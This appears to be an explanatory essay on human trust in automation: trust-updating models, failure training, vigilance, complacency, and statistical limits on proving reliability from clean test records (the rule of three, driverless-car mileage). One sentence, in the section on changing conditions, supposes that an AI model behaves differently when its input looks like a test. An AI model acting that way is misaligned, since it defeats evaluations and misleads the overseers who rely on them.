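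This is weak evidence against a first-failure effect. The experiment ended soon after the second request, so trust may have had too little time to recover. The car is also designed to ask the driver to take over at a known limit, so such a request is not a failure. Before the "first" request, all the drivers had already experienced one request and one mild malfunction in practice.

The same experiment included a real malfunction for about half the drivers. The car signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 but was back at 5.74 by the next measurement. Trust recovered much faster than with the spacecraft aid, perhaps because the car handled its failure safely, whereas the aid gave wrong advice.

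The first failure may matter most when it teaches people something new. Someone who already knows that a machine can fail, and how, learns less from the next failure. Similarly, Wickens (2021) argues in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* that people respond especially badly to the first failure because they do not expect it at all. But how well people cope with a failure need not match how much trust they lose.

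### A simple model of changing trust

A small model shows how these effects can lead to miscalibrated trust. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let trust *T* be the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to the machine's working properly next time. After each success, trust moves a fraction *a* of the way towards 1. After each failure, it moves a fraction *b* of the way towards 0:

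- after a success, new trust = *T* + *a*(1 − *T*)
- after a failure, new trust = *T* − *bT*

If the machine seems to succeed in a share *p* of uses, average trust settles where the expected gains and losses cancel out, at *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). Suppose the machine is 90% reliable, *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.20. Average trust then settles at 0.045 / 0.065, or about 0.69. This is well below 0.90 because the person gives too much weight to failures, even though they see every outcome.

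If the two fractions are equal but the person notices only half the failures and counts the rest as successes, the machine seems to work 95% of the time, and trust settles near 0.95. The table gives all four combinations.

| Failures noticed | Equal fractions | Failures weigh four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Two mistakes can therefore partly cancel out. With the unequal fractions, a person who noticed only about 27% of failures would end up with an average trust of 0.90, which happens to be exactly right. If a better display then revealed every failure, this person's trust would become less accurate.

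The model also reproduces some of the experimental results. One failure lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.72, and it takes about 20 successes to return to 0.90. A second failure immediately after the first lowers trust by 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the first, because there is less trust to lose.

It also shows how a person's trust can stay low permanently. Someone who stops using the machine when their trust falls below 0.6 will stop after two failures in a row, which take their trust from 0.90 to 0.58. Since trust only changes with use, it stays at 0.58 even if the machine never fails again. A machine that is right 90% of the time will eventually fail twice in a row, so many users could give up on it for good.

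### Do real people change their trust in this way?

Recent models fitted to people's trust ratings support parts of this account. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The researchers fitted equations that allowed trust to respond differently depending on whether the robots were finding survivors more slowly than expected or doing well.

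The participants fell into three groups. About 59% gained and lost trust at similar speeds, 33% lost it quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the opposite. In the equation for the second group, trust moves about 1.2% of the way towards a resting level at each time step when performance is disappointing, and about 0.3% when it is good. This four-to-one ratio happens to match the one in the illustration, but the resting levels are not 0 and 1, and the robots' performance also enters the equation directly.

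Even in the largest group, a given change in performance affected trust almost three times as strongly when the robots were doing badly. But the common idea that trust is quick to lose and slow to gain describes some people much better than others. A single equation for everyone had larger worst-case errors than separate equations for each group.

Lee and See also report that some people's trust closely follows a machine's capability while other people's hardly changes. A general willingness to trust does not seem to explain the failure to adjust. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, people who scored high on a scale of general trust in automation detected 53.4% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but Lee and See say this needs further investigation.

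The illustration leaves out any influence on trust other than success and failure. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) tested a simulated car that never failed. A model based only on success and failure would have predicted steadily rising trust for every driver. The 16 drivers passed through construction zones and rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload during the drive. Jeevanandam and Jain modelled each rating from its previous value and whether the car was in a construction zone. Their model fitted several drivers well. In most cases, trust, perceived risk or both best explained when a driver used the automation.

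### Does it help to explain a machine's limits?

If trust goes wrong because people lack information, they need more than a general warning. Reichenbach and colleagues told all the students in their study that the automated aid could be wrong, but a fifth of those who had not yet seen it fail still followed its wrong advice.

A more specific explanation seemed to help in a second experiment at Ulm University, with 47 people. The researchers told some drivers beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and make it stop. These drivers also experienced such a stop in practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. When the car later malfunctioned, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the less informed drivers and then recovered. Among the better informed drivers, it fell only from 5.75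 to 5.67. The explanation did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive.

The groups that experienced the malfunction had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested the change in each group separately, so the results do not show that the groups differed. The drivers who received the explanation also practiced, so either could have caused the effect. Steadier trust was reasonable here because the drivers already knew about the fault and the car stopped safely. If the malfunction had revealed a new danger, trust ought to have fallen.

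### Confidence scores and transparent displays

A display of the machine's confidence might help people judge whether it is likely to be right this time, which an explanation given in advance cannot do. In studies of decision aids (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003; Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) and later of cars, continuous information about reliability helped people reach an appropriate level of trust, particularly when the system malfunctioned.

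Such a display can improve the resolution of people's trust, but only if the confidence scores are accurate. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, accurate scores would let the person follow the machine only in the easy cases. If the machine showed 90% in the hard cases too, the person would follow it in every case and do no better than without scores. People must also notice the display, as the officers of the Royal Majesty failed to do.

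Another approach is to show people the raw data so they can check the machine's answer. Wickens describes an experiment with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. An automated aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft too close to another. Half the participants had a display of the aircraft's altitudes in profile, while the others had only the usual view from above.

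The altitude display greatly reduced the harm from this first failure. It also slightly improved performance when the advice was right, and participants answered questions about the traffic more accurately. Wickens did not report participants' trust, so the display may have improved their decisions without changing how much they trusted the aid. People who can see that a manoeuvre leads towards another aircraft do not need to know how reliable the aid is overall. This works only if they have time to look and the skill to understand what they see.

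### Can explanations make reliance worse?

More information can also do harm. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were worse at detecting and correcting a system's mistakes when they could see more of how it worked. The experimenters suggested that the extra information had overloaded the participants. The altitude display may have succeeded because it showed the one fact controllers needed to check the advice. A description of how a system works gives people more to read but may not help them spot a particular mistake.

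Trust ratings cannot establish whether an explanation works, and they can change when a system's accuracy does not. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a home system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. One asked for confirmation before recording anything, another recorded automatically but offered an undo button, and the third was fully automatic. All three recognised medicines in the same way and gave feedback through the same channels, but the 53 participants rated the fully automatic version lower on trust and transparency.

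Those lower ratings may have been reasonable, because an error is harder to correct without an undo button. But accuracy never varied, so the experiment cannot show which version would have led people to accept correct records and reject wrong ones.

### Does it help to let people experience failures in training?

If people learn most from a first failure, it makes sense for that failure to happen where it does no harm. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tried this with the spacecraft simulation and 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

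The training worked well against missed alarms. Students who had experienced them in training made about 19 checks a minute while everything seemed normal, compared with 14 among those who had only been warned. When the aid missed its first fault, 18.2% of the trained group failed to respond in time, compared with 80% of the warned group. At the second missed fault the figures were 18.2% and 22.2%, apparently because the warned group had learned from the first what the trained group already knew.

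The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. About 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, and the groups showed almost no difference. Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them more watchful when the aid reported no fault. People seem to learn which function is unreliable rather than become suspicious of the whole system.

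This specificity is useful if training covers every important kind of failure, but could be dangerous if it doesn't. In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair system. For some the system was fully reliable, for others it sometimes missed faults, and for the rest it sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They may have concluded that alarms were the system's only weak point.

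The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid without proper checking. The experiments with failure exposure are compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since almost a fifth of the students with failure training still missed the silent alarms. A failure gives people a reason to check, whereas practice with a machine that always works may teach them to stop checking.

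Failure training is also limited to the failures trainers have thought of. Trainers have to make these failures far more common than in real use, or trainees would never see one. A trainee who sees an alarm miss two faults in ten can learn what a missed alarm looks like, but may greatly overestimate how often to expect one. Trainees therefore need to learn the real failure rate separately, and even the designers of a very reliable system may not know it.

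## Why do some failures remain, and how can their rate be known?

Designers fix the failures they foresee and the ones they find in testing, so the failures that remain tend to be rare or to arise in conditions that nobody tested. Researchers therefore have to work out what these failures are and estimate their rate from very few observations.

### What counts as a failure?

Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly. On a narrow definition, the Royal Majesty's autopilot never failed, because it steered accurately by the positions it received. On a very broad one, any automation behaviour that surprises the user is a failure. They reviewed three aviation events that fit the narrow definition poorly, and proposed a taxonomy that distinguishes failures of single components, failures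 in the interaction between parts of the automation, and breakdowns between the automation and its users. Human and organisational slips form a separate category.

The article drew fifteen commentaries, many of which proposed moving the boundary of the concept again. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, would place failures within a whole system of people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, thinks the concept reaches its limits as that boundary expands, and recommends accepting several definitions. Mumaw's reply, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), focuses on whether the display shows the crew what the automation is doing, including in accidents where the automation performed as designed.

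Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, point out that an engineer may not count a sensor as part of the automation, but a pilot who loses the automation's help will. The pilot's view is more useful to someone who has to respond. But anyone counting failures has to settle the definition first, because the Royal Majesty's autopilot failed for 33½ hours if sensors count as part of the automation, and not at all if they don't.

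### Five kinds of residual failure

Components break, wear out or come loose, as the antenna cable did on the Royal Majesty. Van Paassen and colleagues say such problems are most common in sensors and in the motors and actuators that carry out commands, while failures in the computing itself are rare.

A sensor can also work properly and still be inadequate for the task. In "phantom braking", a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, often because its sensors or the software that interprets its camera images misread the scene. The robotaxi company Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough for full autonomy. Waymo has an interest in this debate, since its own cars combine several types of sensor.

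Other failures come from situations the designers did not foresee. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. A device automatically opened the cockpit door when the cabin lost pressure, as designed, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

The best-known recent design error also comes from the 737 MAX. When the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted, its MCAS software pushed the nose down if the single sensor it relied on indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. It repeated the command for as long as these conditions lasted. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the sensor gave a false reading from the start of the flight. Van Paassen and colleagues observe that a person watching the signal would have seen that the aircraft was climbing and accelerating normally, and would have concluded that the sensor was wrong. The revised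 software compares two sensors and acts at most once per event.

Finally, automation can work as designed but not as its user expects. In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a false altitude reading switched its autothrottle, which controls engine power, to the mode meant for just before touchdown. The autothrottle cut the power while the autopilot kept the aircraft on its descent path, so the aircraft slowed, stalled and crashed. Given that reading, both systems followed their programming, but the pilots were expecting the autothrottle to maintain their speed.

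One accident can involve several kinds of failure. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, some data went out with the wrong label, and the errors were so brief that the software's checks missed them. Van Paassen and colleagues classify this as a basic fault combined with a design error.

How many failures designers can foresee depends on a system's surroundings. A lift moves in a closed shaft and stops at a fixed number of floors, so its designers can list nearly everything that might happen to it, but nobody can make such a list for a car in city traffic.

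### Leftover tasks and hidden faults

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process control, describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, but still leave him the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to how anyone would do them.

The leftover tasks are also likely to be hard. If the designers could have specified the right response to a fault, they could probably have programmed it, so the operator gets the faults that have no good procedure. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The argument is strongest for an aircraft or a chemical plant that cannot simply stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and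 cheap.

Automatic control can also hide a fault. A controller compensates for disturbances, so a growing fault may not affect the displayed quantity until the controller reaches its limit. Suppose a tank springs a leak and a controller holds the water level steady by opening the inlet valve. The valve starts 40% open and has to open another 5 percentage points every hour as the leak grows. The level gauge reads normally for 12 hours. Then the valve is fully open and the level begins to drop, by which time the leak is one and a half times the tank's normal flow. Someone working the valve by hand would have noticed much earlier that they had to keep opening it further.

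Something similar happened on Air Transat Flight 236 in 2001, when an automatic system moved fuel into the wing tank that was losing it through a leak. Bainbridge recommends that automation also monitor for unusual movements and fail obviously. In the example, an alarm set to go off when the valve is 60% open would sound after four hours, leaving eight hours to act. Without an alarm, the log for those 12 hours would show a plant running perfectly, which makes such logs unreliable for estimating how often the plant fails.

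### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing in every run, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that a single run goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean runs, set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
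- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three is the number of failures one would expect in *n* runs at the limiting rate. When one expects three, the chance of seeing none is about 5%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short record without complications as proof that an operation is safe. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 1%. A machine that fails on average once in 200 runs would still have a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million failure-free runs, or 1,200 years for someone who uses the machine 2,500 times a year.

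As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, 95% confidence here means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that the rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what was known before the test. The figure 3/*n* is an upper limit on the rate, not a best guess. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

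A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. After one failure in 300 runs, the limit is therefore 1.6%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 474 runs in total, with no second failure.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND research institute, applied the same formula to driverless cars, counting each mile as a run. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

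A clean record of this length would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to answer two harder questions, and the mileage needed for injuries and crashes.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
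| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and about 1.20 in 2024. Using the 2024 figure lowers the first answer to 250 million miles.

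Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That has held up, in that the necessary mileage came only after release. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. In September 2026 its successor, Waymo (2026), reported 270 million autonomous miles, a distance over which human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about three deaths. But reaching roughly the required mileage is not enough to prove the cars safe, because the calculation also requires that nobody died and that the cars, the conditions and the chance of failure stayed the same throughout.

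### When do clean runs count for less?

Developers keep updating the software in driverless cars. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a claim about reliability only if they come from the same version of the software. If a company drives 10 million miles a month and updates its software every month, no version is driven more than 10 million miles before it is replaced. Even a month without deaths would leave an upper limit on the death rate of 30 per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human rate in 2013.

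The earlier miles should still count for something, since most updates presumably make the car better or leave it much the same, but they should not count in full, because an update can also introduce a new fault. The same problem arises when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a way to give partial credit for earlier evidence when a car moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. In their example, if an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 clean summer ones. More winter evidence helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. They have yet to extend the method to software updates.

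A failure rate depends on conditions because it is an average over the situations the machine encounters. In the same example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. If the car failed only in difficult scenarios, and in the same share of them in both seasons, its failure rate would be 56% higher in winter. Similarly, an AI model's failure rate in tests can differ from its rate in use if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

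The third assumption is that runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so a system that meets one tends to meet more. A failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. On the Royal Majesty, one loose cable spoiled every GPS position for a day and a half.

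Clustering can make a record without failures much less informative. If 300 runs consist of 30 groups of ten, and all the runs in a group succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10% instead of 1%. Similarly, a thousand cars running the same software on the same sunny afternoon provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

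Assuming independence does not always lead to overconfidence, however. Salako and Zhao found conditions in which the assumption made little difference, and others in which a clean record justified less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because a few scattered failures may be evidence that failures do not come in clusters, while a clean record gives no evidence about clustering either way.

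### What can one user learn from experience?

As a machine gets better, one person can learn less from their own experience about how good it is. The table shows how likely a user is to see no failures in 1,000 independent uses.

| True failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean uses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

A thousand uses without a failure almost rule out the worst of these machines. They barely help to distinguish the last two, although one fails ten times as often as the other, because nearly all users of either machine would see no failures. Someone who learns only from their own use therefore can't achieve good resolution between such machines. The few users who see a failure early may conclude that the machine is much worse than it is. The table also assumes that users notice every failure, but they miss some.

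Users of a very reliable system can't calibrate their trust by paying closer attention. They have to get the failure rate from someone with more data. The Royal Majesty's officers had long experience with their GPS, but learned almost nothing from it about how often an antenna cable comes loose.

### Where else can evidence come from?

The most direct way to learn the failure rate is to pool the records of a whole fleet. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied Waymo's crashes independently of the company. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That implies about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 64 crashes are enough to estimate the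 rate to within about 25%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But human drivers would cause only about half a death over that distance, so 50 million miles is too few to learn much about the death rate.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but cautions that they should be read in light of the method. The estimate depends on which human drivers and roads the company compares its cars with. A pooled average can also hide a bad record in one city, in one kind of weather or after one update. Such estimates are available only for companies that publish their mileage. IIHS notes that other operators release little or nothing, and that no national rule requires them to.

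Fleet logs may also omit the detail an assessor most needs, which is the kind of failure that occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor can't tell which kind it was. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious attempts to account for this uncertainty can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

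Simulation can supply events that are too rare to test on the road. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a car once in a million miles. Engineers can simulate 10,000 swerves, and if the car avoids the cyclist every time, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than 3 in 10,000 swerves. That is at most 3 collisions of this type in 10 billion miles, a limit that no test fleet could establish on the road. The result covers only this danger, and it holds only if the simulated cyclists behave like real ones and the estimate of how often they swerve is right. "Unknown faults cannot be simulated", as Bainbridge put it, so simulation helps least with failures that designers did not foresee.

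Engineers can also replay a real event to work out what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the outcome does not show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct the path the car would have taken and how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad point out that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may be inconclusive.

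Near misses happen more often than accidents, so their rate is easier to measure. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, analysed 51 months of disengagements, the occasions on which a human test driver took over from one of Waymo's cars, using models in which reliability can change as developers update the software. But a driver may take over unnecessarily, or fail to take over when it matters. Accidents also may not fall in proportion to near misses. An update that stops a car from hesitating at junctions could halve the number of disengagements without preventing any deaths. Where near misses are recorded only through voluntary reports, as in many hospitals, staff report a small share of them, and nobody knows on how many occasions one could have happened.

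Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a machine fails once in 100,000 runs, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean runs the engineer should be more than 99% sure of the lower rate, whereas the rule of three would require 300,000 clean runs. The engineer needs so few runs because they assumed that only two failure rates were possible. A machine that fails once in 10,000 runs would produce the same clean record 74% of the time, but the engineer ruled it out in advance. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a conservative method that requires only a few beliefs from the assessor, considers every set of assumptions consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic result. The assessor still needs good reasons for those beliefs.

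A safety case is a structured argument that sets out those reasons. It breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a critic can see where the argument is weak. Separate standards help cover different kinds of failure. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning parts, and ISO 21448 deals with functions that fall short even though nothing has broken. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds that developers have to maintain the argument after release and use performance indicators to check that its claims still hold.

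A single wrong assumption can invalidate a safety case. Boeing's designers and test pilots assumed that pilots would handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist. But the faulty sensor also fed the captain's altitude and speed displays and set off a stall warning, so the pilots were already dealing with several alarms when MCAS began to push the nose down. More flights without a sensor fault would not have exposed the mistake, but a simulator test that reproduced that one sensor's false readings and all the resulting alarms might have.

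## How well do people watch a system that rarely fails?

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British aircrew were missing German submarines on their radar screens. In his laboratory version of the job, a pointer moved round a blank white face in regular jumps, and observers had to report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

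Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare but important events, and psychologists call its decline over time the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge took from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it.

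In Mackworth's experiment, observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one, so they were still catching nearly three-quarters after two hours. Most of the decline had happened by roughly the half-hour mark. But the double jumps came several times in every half-hour, whereas a plant operator may wait months for a fault, and we cannot tell from Mackworth's experiment how well anyone would do after waiting that long.

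### How general is the decline?

*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* reports that researchers have found a decline in vigilance in a wide variety of tasks that demand sustained attention. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15, and it comes earlier in harder tasks.

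People also detect fewer problems over time when they watch automation. In one driving-simulator experiment, 60 people rode for 40 minutes in a car that steered and held its speed by itself. They had to press a button whenever they saw another car sticking out dangerously into their lane, a hazard the automation could not detect. Their detection rate fell after the first ten minutes and then levelled off. They also did worse when stopped cars, most of them harmless, appeared every two seconds instead of every four. That suggests they had too much to inspect, since boredom should have made them do worse with fewer cars.

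People may detect fewer signals because they get worse at telling a real signal from a harmless event (a loss of sensitivity) or because they start to want more evidence before they respond (a stricter criterion). *Beyond detection rate* warns that detection rates alone cannot separate these two causes. False alarms can help distinguish them.

Suppose an observer reports 80% of signals and raises a false alarm at 10% of harmless events. A standard measure of sensitivity, *d′*, is *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here it is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. An hour later the observer reports only 65% of signals. If the false-alarm rate has dropped to about 4%, *d′* is still about 2.12, and the observer has only become more cautious. If the rate is still 10%, *d′* has dropped to 1.67, and the observer has become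 worse at telling signals from harmless events.

False alarms fell over time in the driving experiment too, so some of that decline may have been due to caution. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an analysis that found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention, but later studies with the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. McCarley and colleagues (2026) also found changes in bias and lapses but not in sensitivity.

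The cause of the decline in vigilance affects what might help. In *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial introducing a collection of new studies, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say that no single theory explains it after more than 75 years of work. Some theories hold that attention runs out, and others that people keep weighing the task against more interesting things to think about. Two of the studies in the collection found that greater motivation and interest reduced the decline, which is hard to explain if attention just runs out. This also weakens Bainbridge's claim about highly motivated people, though the studies found a smaller decline rather than none. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible even in principle.

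### Why an alarm does not settle the matter

If an alarm monitors a system, someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Bainbridge accepts that this may require "alarms on alarms", and doubts that operators can do the job, because they won't monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A traditional remedy is to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The hourly plotting on the Royal Majesty had the same weakness, and it also relied on the GPS.

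Companies automate a decision because a computer can make it faster, or take more into account, than a person can. Even an operator who never got bored therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that judgment is as a check. Bainbridge therefore suggests that where a person must monitor the details, the computer should work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

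People spot frequent events better than rare ones, so adding artificial events might improve their monitoring. Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Checking also takes effort. In a study by Ephrath, people performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

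### The complacency experiments

Complacency means checking automation less often than one should, and therefore missing failures or noticing them late. Pilots and accident investigators used the word long before anyone tested the idea. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance.

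Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and watched a system-monitoring task in which automation was supposed to detect malfunctions, all at the same time. When the automation missed one, the participant had to catch it. For some participants the automation caught 88% of malfunctions throughout, and for others it caught only a little over half. For the rest, it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

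Participants who monitored automation while also doing other tasks detected 33% of its failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was.

This last result does not fit the simplest reading of Bainbridge. People with nothing else to do watched the gauges very well throughout the half-hour sessions. Detection suffered when they had other work to do and the automation gave them no reason to think anything had changed. People supervising real systems usually have other work, so the good result may be less realistic than the poor one. But it suggests that taking tasks away from supervisors could help more than urging them to pay attention.

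Even the better automation in this experiment missed one malfunction in eight, so its failures were not rare. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested whether people would notice a single failure. About half of the participants caught it while also doing other tasks. De Waard and colleagues (1999) found a similar rate in a driving simulator. The automation stopped keeping a proper distance, and drivers had to take over to avoid ending up 10 centimetres behind the car in front. Only half of the 20 participants did so. This is weaker evidence about monitoring, because some of those who did not take over may have seen the gap closing and expected the car to deal with it.

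Professionals can also become worse at spotting problems when automation helps them. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that private pilots with instrument ratings detected engine faults less well with an automated alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air traffic controllers an aid that predicted when aircraft would come too close together. When the aid missed such a conflict, controllers were less likely to spot it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had also looked at the radar display less.

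### What does practice change?

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and novices, but only when manual tasks competed with the automated task for their attention. It also found that practice did not eliminate complacency, perhaps because practice does not remove that competition.

Experiencing failures in training can help, but the effect may not last. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, found that participants caught more "silent defects", errors in work that seems to have gone well, right after a visible failure. This advantage shrank if the agent completed another task correctly first. One participant, after failing a task without realising it, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly in the next round. If a single success can undo some of that suspicion, a system that fails once a year will give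 its users little lasting reason to check.

### How often should a person check?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue that a missed failure does not prove that the operator was complacent or should have checked more. Checking takes time from other work, so when failures are rare the best policy may be to check rarely, and an operator who does so will sometimes miss one. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they also object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

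A small model makes the argument precise. Suppose a machine fails at random λ times an hour on average, each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs *L*, and each check costs *c* and always reveals a failure. A person who checks every *T* hours pays *c*/*T* per hour for checking. Failures happen on average halfway between two checks, so each lasts *T*/2 hours and costs *LT*/2. The total cost per hour is then:

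- *c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

- −*c*/*T*² + λ*L*/2 = 0
- *T* = √(2*c*/(λ*L*))

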